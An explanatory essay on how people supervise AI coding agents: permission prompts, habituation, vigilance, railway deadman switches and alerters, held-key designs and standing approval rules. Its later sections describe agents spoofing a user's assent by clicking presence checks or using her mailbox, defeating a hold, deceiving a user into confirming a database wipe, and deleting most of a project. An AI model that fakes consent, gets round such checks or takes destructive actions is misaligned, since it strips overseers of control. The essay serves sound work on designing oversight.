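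ACCA also can't respond to a change that nobody monitors, whereas a lease runs out whether or not anyone has noticed a problem. Nor does ACCA respond to the user's silence. If she walks away and nothing else changes, the agent continues unless the policy requires a recent approval from her. The two therefore work best together. For example, a lease could normally last ten minutes but end at once if the agent's model changes. OWASP, a software security organization whose guidance Shajari cites, likewise recommends both a new authorization for each action and permissions that expire, to handle the case where a user lowers a purchasing agent's spending limit partway through a job.

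## What repeated prompts and long watching do to people

Someone who renews an agent's lease 60 times an hour probably won't think about the sixtieth renewal as carefully as the first. This is habituation, in which people respond less and less to something that recurs without consequence. It weakens both approvals and frequent renewals because both make people answer the same kind of question repeatedly.

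Hold-to-continue spares the user repeated prompts, but she may have to watch for an hour while nothing goes wrong. People who watch for a rare event get worse at noticing it as time passes, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. A user who is ready to let go of the key may therefore still miss the action that should have made her do so.

### One dangerous command among the prompts

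When Anthropic announced in August 2026 that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code, it published an experiment on how well people handle permission prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

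The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers approved. If the testers had served as a second check behind the reviewer, they would have caught only six of the 116 commands it missed.

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The reviewer's refusal rate stayed the same.

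Habituation would produce that decline, but it may not be the only cause. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people at different points in a session. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose those points. If people who clicked through quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, they made up a larger share of the testers at that point, which explains part of the decline.

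Repetition within the session cannot explain most of the misses either, since the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. Some may have already been in the habit of clicking yes from their own work. Others may not have understood the commands, or may have seen no reason to worry about them.

The participants had less reason to worry than most developers do, because they worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects, and could reasonably assume that nothing in it was worth protecting. But knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful, so the net effect is hard to guess. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, since the reviewer is part of its product. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is so wide that it would probably remain after substantial correction, but 13.6% is a poor estimate of what developers catch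 in their own code. The study also compared the reviewer with ordinary clicking, not with careful review, and *How we built Claude Code auto mode* warns that the reviewer does not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

People have done much better in other experiments. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's work, which included actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Those asked to approve each action individually refused 142 of 238 such actions. The volunteers who tested Hossain and colleagues' approval screens refused between 45% and 76% of forbidden requests, depending on the screen.

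| Study | How common bad requests were | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One per session, sometimes after more than 50 others | 13.6% |
| *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* | Seven per person in a simulated day | 59.7% |
| Hossain and colleagues | Six of every 12 | 45% to 76% |

The tasks and requests differed, so the table can't isolate the effect of rarity, but rarity probably made some difference. A volunteer who has just refused two requests out of four expects to refuse more. A developer who has approved forty harmless requests expects the next one to be harmless too, and is nearly always right. Anyone who tests an approval screen with a short series of mostly bad requests is therefore likely to overestimate how well it will work in daily use.

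*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires, and concludes that sending that person too many actions to review can make an agent less safe. An attacker could exploit this by flooding the reviewer with requests, so the harness needs to limit how many it passes on.

### Why people reject plans more often than actions

Anthropic suggests that many Claude Code users approve actions by reflex, and its experiment supports that. Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests for single actions, but these rates are weaker evidence of reflexive approval, because even a perfectly careful user would approve 97 of 100 requests if those 97 were harmless.

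People may also reject a safe plan because it isn't what they had in mind, and rejecting it lets them ask for another before the agent has done any work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to classify the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only about 20% of those about how to do it. If users mostly leave the how to the agent, they will have fewer objections to its individual steps, especially once they have approved the plan.

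Single actions are also often harder to judge than plans. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports about agents and users' files, found that prompts show commands but not their effects on the files. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script can contain anything. A plan is usually in ordinary language, and the user can compare it with what she asked for.

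Habituation may explain some of the remaining gap, since users see far fewer plans than action requests. Selection may also explain some of it, if the people who ask for a plan already intended to check the work. Measuring the difference in care would require planting the same mistake in a plan for some users and in a single action request for others, and Anthropic reports no such test.

### What practitioners say they do

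In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied how software practitioners decide on permission requests in their own work. They interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others to see whether the same patterns appeared more widely. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default.

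A third of the respondents said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues think this is probably an underestimate. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike: "So after that, I stopped caring." Another pointed out that an agent meant to save time fails to do so if the user has to click something every ten seconds.

About 77% of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. If they are right, skimming routine prompts does little harm, but people have to read a request before they can tell that it deserves a closer look, and Anthropic's testers mostly approved a command that should have stood out.

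Self-reports can't show whether these practitioners would have done better than the testers. Their answers are somewhat inconsistent, since 70% said they pay close attention to permissions but fewer than half said they read the requests carefully. The respondents also volunteered, partly through online communities about AI agents, so they may have stronger views on permissions than most users.

Before the experiment in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read consent prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away. Other users turn the prompts off altogether, so the agent acts without asking for approval.

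### Watching for something rare

During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals on long watches. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he described a two-hour laboratory version of their task. A pointer moved around a blank dial one small step per second. Observers had to press a key whenever it took a double step, which happened at irregular intervals, twelve times in each half hour.

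Only 12 of the roughly 1,800 movements in each half hour were double steps, and observers missed about 16% of them in the first half hour and about 26% in the second. The miss rate then rose only slightly, to 28% in the last half hour. Mackworth found that this decline in performance largely disappeared when observers alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, or when someone told them how they were doing.

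Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) reviewed later research in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* and argued that sustained watching uses up mental effort. On a demanding task, attention can begin to slip within minutes. Because watching looks restful, this decline is easy to mistake for laziness.

A user holding a key while an agent works has a similar job. Most of what scrolls past is fine, and she has to spot the rare line that isn't. Mackworth's percentages don't apply to her, though. A double step takes no thought to recognize, while a wrong command may look much like a right one, and a good agent will make far fewer than 12 mistakes in half an hour. But she has a stake in the work, and it is more interesting than a blank dial.

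Half an hour is still a reasonable first guess at how long one person should hold a key without a break. The 17-minute run of invitations fits within that limit. A longer job needs a pause at a safe state or a second person to take over. Unlike a radar watch, an agent can usually stop while its supervisor rests.

### Supervising a coding agent

The best recent evidence on agents concerns people checking finished work, so it bears on holds only indirectly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail and was pointed out in a comment. In the last two, it had a silent defect that passed the checks. Participants were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

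Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results, or 39%. They seldom realized that they had missed one. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Skill in Python seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although the groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

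A visible failure appeared to make people more careful, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, but the difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for the task. If the effect is real, a user who has just caught an agent's mistake can't count on staying alert for the rest of the run.

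Participants missed defects for reasons such as relying on generic checks or misreading the evidence. The vigilance decrement doesn't explain these misses, because participants spent minutes on each task and chose what to look at. Someone holding a key could fail in the same ways in the first five minutes, before tiredness has any effect.

The recordings of participants' typing and cursor movements matter more for anyone designing a hold. Participants spent 62% of the time not typing in tasks where they fixed the silent defect, compared with 43% in tasks where they missed it. Typing speed and cursor distance didn't distinguish the two. Those who fixed the defect had probably stopped to read or think. OpenAI's watch mode paused the agent when the user became inactive, so it could have interrupted careful readers while letting the agent continue for people who were busy and missing things.

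A clearer display of the agent's work may not be enough either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a redesigned record of the agent's steps helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy.

Over months, supervising an agent may also erode the skill that supervision depends on. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that the more an industrial machine does, the less practice its operator gets at the work they must take over when it fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this argument to AI agents, and recommends rotating supervisors and training them to recognize their own fatigue. It is a position paper that draws on earlier research, so it gives reasons to expect the effect in people who supervise agents but does not measure it.

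### When experienced users interrupt

When given the choice, users seem to move from approving actions toward watching as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026, when it still asked for approval by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

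More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work, which ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.) Anthropic interprets this as a switch from approving every step to intervening when something goes wrong.

That is plausible, but some of the increase could occur even if users don't watch more closely. A user who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing its next request. Once approval is automatic, she can stop it only by interrupting.

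People mostly interrupt for mundane reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which a model sorted into categories, the most common reason (32%) was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. So people watch at least some of the time, and they use a stop control. The data can't show how many harmful actions they missed, because nobody interrupts an action they didn't notice.

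Most turns are also too short for attention to fade, with a median of about 45 seconds. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th-percentile length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, which is long enough for a vigilance decrement if anyone is watching. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees scrolled through YouTube while Codex worked. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69% said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary, but 40% said they sometimes let them run with little monitoring. The developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) mostly delegated small tasks, for which they could skip live monitoring and check the result afterward.

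Experienced users glance at the agent now and then and step in when they see a reason. A held key would change this habit more than support it, because they would have to stay for the whole turn, including the parts they now consider safe to ignore.

### The load in one hour

Anthropic's usage figures allow a rough comparison of how much work each design makes for the user. They show an average of about ten actions per user message. If those ten actions take 45 seconds in total, the agent takes about 800 actions in an hour of continuous work. Suppose that one in ten, or 80 an hour, has consequences that call for consent, and that the rest are harmless, such as reading files.

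The table's times for judging a request are the medians from Hossain and colleagues' experiment: 16.3 seconds with a short description and 33.2 seconds with the best screen. The five minutes for reading a plan and the ten seconds for a simple renewal are guesses.

| Design | What the user does | Her time per hour of agent work |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Answers 80 requests | 22 minutes with short descriptions, 44 with the better screen |
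| Approval of a plan | Reads one plan | 5 minutes |
| Held key | Watches and presses throughout | 60 minutes |
| Lease of five consequential actions | Renews 16 times | 3 minutes to confirm that she is there, 22 to judge every action |

Approving each action is a bigger burden than the 22 minutes she spends reading. The agent waits while she reads, so an hour of its work takes 82 minutes. A new request arrives after every 45 seconds of that work, so she can't do much else in between. She would obviously be tempted to click yes after two seconds each time, which would get her through all 80 requests in under three minutes.

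Both kinds of fatigue would have time to set in. After about 38 minutes of agent work, she would have answered 50 requests, and Anthropic's testers caught only about 5% of dangerous commands once they had answered that many. If she were holding a key instead, she would be in the second half hour of her watch by then, when Mackworth's observers missed a quarter of the signals.

Which method takes less work depends on the agent's pace, because approving takes longer with more requests and holding takes longer with more time. If the agent spent most of the hour running tests and made only six consequential requests, approving them would take less than two minutes, but holding the key would still take sixty. For the 2,000 invitations, approving each message at 16.3 seconds would take nine hours, while the hold lasts 17 minutes. A hold therefore best suits a short burst of many similar actions,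 and separate approvals best suit a few consequential actions spread over a long job.

### The missing comparison

These figures measure effort, but a designer would rather know whether users catch more mistakes by holding or by approving. No published study appears to have directly compared the two for AI agents, and researchers have had few holds to test. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of research and products, found approval prompts in 15 production systems and classified them as the only kind of mechanism that pauses an agent for a human decision.

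The study closest to a direct comparison is *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), in which 48 people supervised agents on live websites under four strategies. The strategies differed in how much users delegated and how closely they stayed involved. The choice of strategy had a more reliable effect on how often users encountered problematic actions than on whether they corrected the ones they could see. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but users did not improve as much at stepping in.

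Chen and colleagues also found that, even when people had a control, whether they intervened depended partly on whether they could recognize a risky moment as one that needed their judgment. During a hold, a harness could mark such moments by slowing the agent and sounding a tone just before a deletion or a payment. The tone would have to be rare, or users would get used to it as they do to prompts.

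## When the signal arrives without an attentive person

The assent signal can arrive even when nobody is following the work. A harness can't detect attention directly. It registers a held key or a click, and its designer has assumed that somebody meant it. Railway engineers made the same assumption about pedals and buttons, and accident investigators have found several ways it can be wrong.

### The weight of a driver's legs

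At about 7:14 a.m. on 31 January 2003, a passenger train from Sydney overturned on a curve south of Waterfall station while going about 117 kilometers per hour, where the limit was 60. The driver and six of the 47 passengers died. According to the official investigation, NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall*, the driver had very probably become incapacitated soon after leaving the station, with the train at full power. A special commission of inquiry determined that he had suffered a sudden cardiac arrest, according to Research Data Australia.

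The train had a device for this situation. The driver had to keep a foot pedal in its middle position or keep a handle twisted. Too little or too much pressure on the pedal would apply the emergency brakes, as with a robot's three-position switch. Investigators tested the device after the accident and found that it worked. The driver weighed about 118 kilograms, and the weight of his legs most likely held the pedal in the middle.

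To test this, the investigators recruited three police officers of the driver's height and weight and had them act unconscious in a train simulator. The weight of their legs held the pedal in place when both feet were forward on it, and one foot was enough when their legs were crossed. Tests on a moving train gave the same results. The investigators concluded that anyone over 110 kilograms could hold the pedal in place without meaning to.

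On this train and five others, the pedal took 84 to 96 newtons to engage, but then stayed engaged until the force fell to between 39 and 54. The specification set no minimum for the release force. The inspection every 90 days also missed the problem, because an engineer only pressed the pedal until a light came on, which didn't test whether the pedal would respond if the driver collapsed.

The railway had known about the weakness for 14 years. In November 1988, an instructor reported that "the weight of my legs will hold the deadman". The manufacturer first replied that it couldn't reproduce this, then accepted in 1991 that it was theoretically possible for someone over 115 kilograms. The investigators found no evidence that anyone had made the device safer since.

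Someone who builds a held key for an agent should test it by imitating the emergency, as the police officers did, and not just by pressing and releasing it. A load of 50 or 60 grams typically keeps a computer key down, and a sleeping person's hand weighs much more than that.

The guard at the back of the train was supposed to be a backup, since he could also apply the emergency brakes. But nobody had trained him to recognize a runaway train, and he knew the driver as a careful man. He realized something was wrong only when the train didn't brake at the usual place. A colleague who is meant to step in when an agent's supervisor falls asleep could make the same mistake, especially if she can see only an indicator that the key is down.

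These trains had no vigilance device. The train overturned about 70 seconds after the driver applied full power. A study for the special commission concluded that a vigilance device like those already used on another local fleet would have braked the train in time. The investigators still didn't consider such a device a full substitute for the pedal, because in other places a train could reach a dangerous speed in less time than the device's cycle.

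### Answering an alarm while asleep

A driver can sometimes respond to a vigilance device while asleep, though not while unconscious. At 3:13 a.m. on 9 August 1990, a freight train failed to stop at a signal near Sugar Valley, Georgia, and collided with another train, killing three crew members. The alerter, the train's vigilance device, should have gone off about a minute after the driver last moved the throttle. The train kept going, so he had presumably reset it.

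The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, thought he might have done this in his sleep. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1991) explains that a sleeping person can perceive a familiar light through closed eyelids and respond to it by reflex. The investigators inferred the reset from how far the train traveled without stopping, and they found only that the cause was an engineer who was "asleep, distracted, or inattentive".

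The NTSB put more trust in alerters after a collision at Anding, Mississippi, in July 2005, which killed all four people on two freight trains. The train that ran past the stop signal had no alerter. Its crew had about four minutes between first seeing the warning signal and passing the stop signal. At the train's 45 miles per hour, the current US formula gives an interval of 53 seconds, so an alerter would have gone off four or five times in those four minutes. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) calls it unlikely that the engineer could have reset it that often by reflex "without any increase in his awareness".

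Six years later, investigators obtained a recording of several resets in a row. On 17 April 2011, near Red Oak, Iowa, a coal train hit the back of a stationary maintenance train at 23 miles per hour, killing the coal train's two crew members. NTSB's *Collision of BNSF Coal Train With the Rear End of Standing BNSF* (2012) reports that the alerter had gone off three times in the last 15 minutes. Each time, the engineer pressed the reset button only after a light had flashed for five seconds and an alarm had sounded for another two or three. The NTSB concluded that both crew members had fallen asleep. It thought the sound had probably woken the engineer just long enough to press the button, as people do with a snooze alarm.

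This weakens the argument about Anding but doesn't refute it. At the coal train's low speed, the alerter waited about two minutes before each alarm, so the engineer had more time to drift off again than he would have had at 45 miles per hour. He also adjusted the throttle several times during those 15 minutes and may have been awake for part of that time. But the NTSB doesn't treat throttle changes as good evidence of alertness. After an earlier collision at Macdona, Texas, it argued that engineers practice these movements so much that they can make them while falling asleep. If that is right, it is a problem for alerters in general, because they treat a throttle movement as a sign that the engineer is alert.

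The engineer at Red Oak did nothing for 1 minute 53 seconds after his last throttle change, while his train covered 3,344 feet. The stationary train it hit was in view for about the last 43 seconds. The next alarm was due about seven seconds after the crash.

It is hard to say how many accidents alerters prevent. A US working group found that lack of alertness probably contributed to nearly 30% of collisions over a five-year period, and that about 70% of the locomotives in those collisions had alerters. Union Pacific, one of the largest American railroads, told the NTSB after a collision in 2003 that a similar share of its locomotives, about 68%, had them. If alerters prevented most collisions of this kind, locomotives with alerters should make up a smaller share of the collisions than of the fleet. The comparison is rough because it uses one railroad's fleet but collisions from many railroads,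 and because locomotives with alerters may do more of the long night runs.

On one large railroad, alerters applied the brakes four times in the first half of 2006 because the engineer hadn't responded. Nobody knows how many of those trains would otherwise have crashed. The Federal Railroad Administration expected its 2012 alerter rule to reduce accidents only slightly. It valued the reduction at $2.3 million over 20 years, against costs of $4.5 million. However, most freight locomotives already had alerters by then.

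How long a person takes to answer may be more informative than the answer. After Red Oak, the NTSB suggested combining data from alerters and event recorders into a "fatigue signature" that could prompt managers to intervene. A harness could likewise record how quickly the user renews. If she responds three times in a row only after the sound starts, she may be dozing. If she always clicks within a third of a second, she probably isn't reading anything. Neither pattern proves inattention, but either would be a good reason for the harness to pause the agent at the next safe state and show her what it has done.

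### A horn that reset the alerter

Two Union Pacific freight trains collided head-on at Hoxie, Arkansas, at 2:28 a.m. on 17 August 2014, killing two crew members. Unlike at Red Oak, where a person pressed the button, a machine had probably been resetting the alerter on one of the trains.

The engineer of the southbound train had turned on a horn sequencer, which automatically repeats the long-long-short-long pattern that trains must sound at road crossings. Using the horn resets an alerter. On this series of 40 locomotives, the factory had wired the sequencer so that every blast reset the alerter, even though the engineer had caused only the first one.

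The Federal Railroad Administration's *Locomotive Alerters Resetting Without Direct Engineer Action* (2015) reconstructs the last minutes before the crash from a recorder and a camera on a trailing locomotive, because the recorder on the leading one was destroyed. The engineer turned on the sequencer 4 minutes 53 seconds before impact, and it ran for 4 minutes 6 seconds. He changed the throttle once during that time but did nothing after passing a signal that warned of the stop ahead. The agency says he turned the sequencer off 44 seconds before impact, although its other figures imply 47. The alerter's interval at 45 miles per hour was 53 seconds, so it could not have gone off in that time.

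The agency found two periods while the sequencer was running in which the alerter could otherwise have sounded. The NTSB, however, told railroads that different wiring would have given the crew at least three warnings, according to AP's *Automatic horn may be behind fatal Arkansas train crash*. The NTSB's *Collision of Two Union Pacific Railroad Freight Trains* lists the sequencer among the contributing factors, but the main cause was that the crew had fallen asleep.

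The Federal Railroad Administration said it could not determine whether an alarm would have prevented the collision. That caution seems right, since the engineer at Red Oak apparently slept through most of three alarm cycles and still reset the alerter each time. But the wiring at Hoxie removed any chance that an alarm would wake the crew, or that the train would brake by itself if they didn't respond.

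Christopher Hart, the NTSB's acting chairman, said in a statement that the alerters were "acting from automated events as if they had been human ...", ISHN reported. US rules now require a direct action by the engineer to reset an alerter. Moving the horn handle counts as a direct action, but the later blasts of an automatic sequence must not reset the alerter. Union Pacific modified its 40 locomotives, and the agency advised other railroads to check theirs.

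### Wedged pedals

People also defeat these controls on purpose. The Waterfall investigators found no sign that the driver of the crashed train had done so, but they learned that some of his colleagues wedged the pedal in position. They examined 29 randomly chosen cars of the same type and found similar wear marks in all of them. Maintenance workers may have made some of the marks, though the investigators thought drivers were the more likely cause. Nobody can tell from the marks how many drivers wedged the pedal or how often.

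Discomfort may have been one reason. The railway's files included complaints from drivers that the deadman system was hard to use and caused injuries resembling repetitive strain. In 1991 the NTSB observed that American engineers had often tampered with earlier types of alerter because the devices were intrusive or interfered with their work. The type at Sugar Valley was better in this respect, but it was so easy to reset that a person could do it without thinking. Making a control harder to satisfy reduces the chance that a sleeping person will do so by reflex, but it gives everyone else more reason to disable it.

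Something similar has happened in cars. Some driver-assistance systems check that the driver has a hand on the steering wheel, and some drivers have hung weights on the wheel to satisfy the check.

A user who has to hold a key for 17 minutes several times a day will also be tempted to defeat the hold. If she does, the result may be worse than having no hold, because the log will show that someone supervised the whole run, and her colleagues may rely on it. If she doesn't want to supervise, the harness should let her openly hand the decisions to software, so that the log is at least accurate. If many users defeat a hold, the designer should reconsider which parts of the task need one before making it harder to defeat.

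### What each countermeasure can detect

The simplest remedy for the problem at Waterfall is to make the person let go and press again at intervals, as the German Sifa does every 30 seconds. Neither an unconscious person nor a wedge can do this, but a sleeping person might be able to if the movement has become a habit.

Factory machines with two-hand controls often have an *anti-tie-down* circuit. It prevents a new cycle from starting until both buttons have come up, so if someone fastens one down, the machine won't start again after the current cycle. Many of these controls also require the operator to press both buttons within half a second of each other, which is hard to do if one is fixed in place.

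Such circuits suit a press because each stroke lasts only a second or so, and the operator must press the controls again to start the next one. An agent sending 2,000 invitations at two a second could run for 17 minutes in a single cycle. The designer would have to divide up the run, for example by having the harness stop after every 200 messages, or 100 seconds, until the user releases the key and presses it again. Requiring both hands would add little, since a user can press two keys without looking at the screen, and it would exclude people who can use only one hand.

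A check that requires thought should be harder to pass while asleep. The NTSB asked for alerters of this kind after Sugar Valley, and the Federal Railroad Administration paid for two contracts to develop proposals. A prototype had been proposed by 1997, but the contractor didn't continue because it thought the market was too small. In 1999 the NTSB recommended that the agency require such alerters on lines without automatic train separation. Union Pacific told the NTSB in 2000 that the alerters it was installing were "cognitive", but admitted that the level of cognition was "not optimal". The NTSB closed its recommendation in 2002 after concluding that the alerters it had asked for didn't exist.

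These checks may be easier to build for agents than for trains. A train driver who is solving a puzzle isn't watching the track, but a harness can display questions about the work itself. For example, it might show three folders and have the user pick the one the agent has just changed. To answer, the user has to look at what the agent has done. The harness should take the correct answer from its own log rather than from the agent's account. Answering 40 such questions an hour would be exhausting, and users might learn to look up the answer without considering whether the change was right. An occasional question at an unpredictable moment would probably work better, though designers would need to test this.

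Another option is to watch the person directly. The NTSB had already recommended cameras facing the crew, and after Red Oak it suggested that software could analyze the images, sound the alerter if the engineer appeared to be asleep and notify the dispatch center. Software could use a laptop's camera to pause an agent when its user closes her eyes or leaves. But a camera can't show whether she understands what she is looking at, and many people would object to being filmed while they work and so have a reason to disable it.

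The table gives a rough judgment of how well each measure would work for someone supervising an agent.

| Measure | Unconscious user | User responding by reflex | Signal from other software | Deliberate defeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release and press again at intervals | Detects it | May miss it | Misses it | Detects a fixed key |
| Anti-tie-down circuit | Detects it at the next start | May miss it | Misses it | Detects a fixed key at the next start |
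| Question about the work | Detects it | Usually detects it | Depends on whether the software can answer | Makes it harder |
| Camera on the user | Usually detects it | Detects closed eyes | Detects an empty chair | Makes it harder |
| Separate device that the agent can't operate | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it | Misses it |

### When the agent can press the key

On a train, a machine could reset the alerter only through unusual wiring. An agent, however, may use the same keyboard, browser and mailbox as the user supervising it. If the harness emails her to ask for a renewal and the agent can use her mailbox, a reply from her address doesn't show that she wrote it.

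This can happen without any intent to deceive. Suppose a user asks an agent to fill in a long series of web forms and to close any boxes that get in the way. When the harness displays a box asking whether the user is still there, the agent may click yes because it was told to close such boxes. The harness then records consent that the user did not give.

Activity is an equally unreliable signal on a shared computer. If opening a changed file restarts the harness's timer, and the agent also opens files on the user's desktop, the harness may count the agent's activity as the user's. The busier the agent was, the less often the harness would check whether anyone was watching, much as the repeated horn blasts kept the alerter at Hoxie from sounding.

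The harness should accept assent only through a channel that the agent can't use, such as an app on a phone it can't access or a security key that the user has to touch. If the signal has to come from the shared computer, the harness should ignore all input that its own tools generate, and it shouldn't attribute an action to the user if it can't tell where the action came from. It should also log which device sent each signal, so that an investigator can later separate the user's actions from the agent's.

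A separate device doesn't make anyone pay attention. A user can renew a lease on her phone while half asleep, just as the engineer at Red Oak apparently reset his alerter. The designer needs one measure to confirm that a person sent the signal and another to confirm that the person was alert.

### The live man switch

One open-source project built a held key specifically to keep AI agents from confirming a command that permanently deletes everything in the project's database. Its design note, *ADR-021*, describes the risk that a user will ask an agent to "clean up the database" and that the agent, trying to help, will run this command. A password wouldn't prevent this because the agent may already have the user's credentials, and a confirmation prompt wouldn't either because the agent can answer yes.

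The project uses a "live man switch". When someone runs the command, a warning appears and the person has to hold down Enter for three seconds while a bar fills. The program checks the key every half second and cancels the command if the person lets go too early. Once the bar is full, the person releases Enter, presses the space bar and types their password. If nobody touches the key for ten seconds, the program stops and displays a message for any agent reading it, with a description of what the command would delete and an instruction to ask the agent's human to run the command.

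A smaller form of the problem at Hoxie occurred with the space bar. When someone holds down a key, the computer generates repeated keypresses, and in an early version of the program these carried over into the next prompt. The program now discards the extra presses and waits for a different key.

In the project's tests, people took 5.2 seconds on average and succeeded 98% of the time, but the note doesn't give the number of participants. It describes the switch as a way to add friction and prevent accidents, not as security against a determined adversary. It says that software can get past the check, but that an agent would need minutes or hours to do so, long enough for a person to notice. That is doubtful for an agent that already operates the user's keyboard as part of its normal work. Because people with motor disabilities may struggle to hold the key, the note proposes voice confirmation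 or a hardware token as alternatives.

Even a real person holding the key may not know what she is agreeing to. The note describes a deceptive agent that promises the user a cake if she types the reset command and holds Enter for three seconds. It treats this as a different kind of threat from the overeager agent the switch is meant to stop. The warning on the screen would help in both cases if she read it.

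Although the user holds a key, this is an approve-then-execute control, because the three-second hold comes before the deletion and letting go afterward doesn't stop it. A two-hand trip on a power press works the same way. To make the switch hold-to-continue, the project would have to delete the data in small portions and check before each one that the user was still holding the key.

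## Letting rules or software give the approval

A user who is tired of answering prompts can write a rule to answer them automatically or use a second model to do so. In both cases, the harness receives an approval that she didn't give at the time. Whether it still counts as her consent depends on what she knew when she handed over the decision and how closely the later action matches what she had in mind.

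### Rules that answer in advance

Narrow standing rules are the easiest to defend. A developer who allows `npm test`, the usual command for running a project's tests, knows roughly what she is agreeing to each time. Anthropic reported that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and that the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

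Many of these rules were broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allowed any command and another 43% allowed a general-purpose interpreter such as Python, but it doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with rules. A rule that allows Python permits almost anything, since a script can contain any command. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff also allowed every command beginning with "python". One person's settings always allowed a command that starts a second Codex agent with its approvals switched off.

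Rules that forbid commands have the opposite weakness. A rule against `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, doesn't stop a Python script from deleting them. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, filters that checked a command's text instead of its effect contributed to 52 of the 290 reports. The researchers built a filesystem that attaches rules to files, so a rule protecting a user's passwords applies to any command that would read them.

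Other users turn off the approval prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with prompts bypassed, and 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. User review was among the causes in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of those, the user had let actions run without being asked, and in 31 a prompt appeared but didn't show what the command would do; some reports fall into both groups. One Cursor user agreed to let the agent delete duplicate files and turned off deletion protection so that it could. The setting covered every file, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

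The reports are public complaints from February 2024 to March 2026. They leave out sessions in which skipping the prompts did no harm, so they can't show how much skipping them raises the risk.

A permission can also last longer or cover more than the user expects. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* warns that an approval for "this session" can still apply when the user resumes the session, even if she closed the window. According to Snowflake's *Permission modes*, changing the approval mode in one Cortex Code chat changes it for every project on the machine.

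The Cursor user Paul_Boudreaux described a worse case in *Run mode not respected*. The prompt to approve a single command included a pre-ticked box that switched the user's standing setting from a fixed list of allowed commands to automatic review. A reply on Cursor's forum called the box an intentional nudge but admitted that it "isn't clear enough on consent". That understates the problem, because someone who approves one command hasn't agreed to change how all later commands are approved.

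### When the rule is to ask again

The simulated-day experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested whether 113 people who didn't work in software could control an agent better with rules they wrote themselves, in plain language, before it started. The day had 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport, and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass.

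One group of participants approved or refused every action. In a second group, a model approved some actions and sent the rest to the participant. The third group first wrote four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Every action approved by hand | Model reviews first | Own rules |
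|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.7% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreaching actions approved when the participant was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s, including writing the rules |

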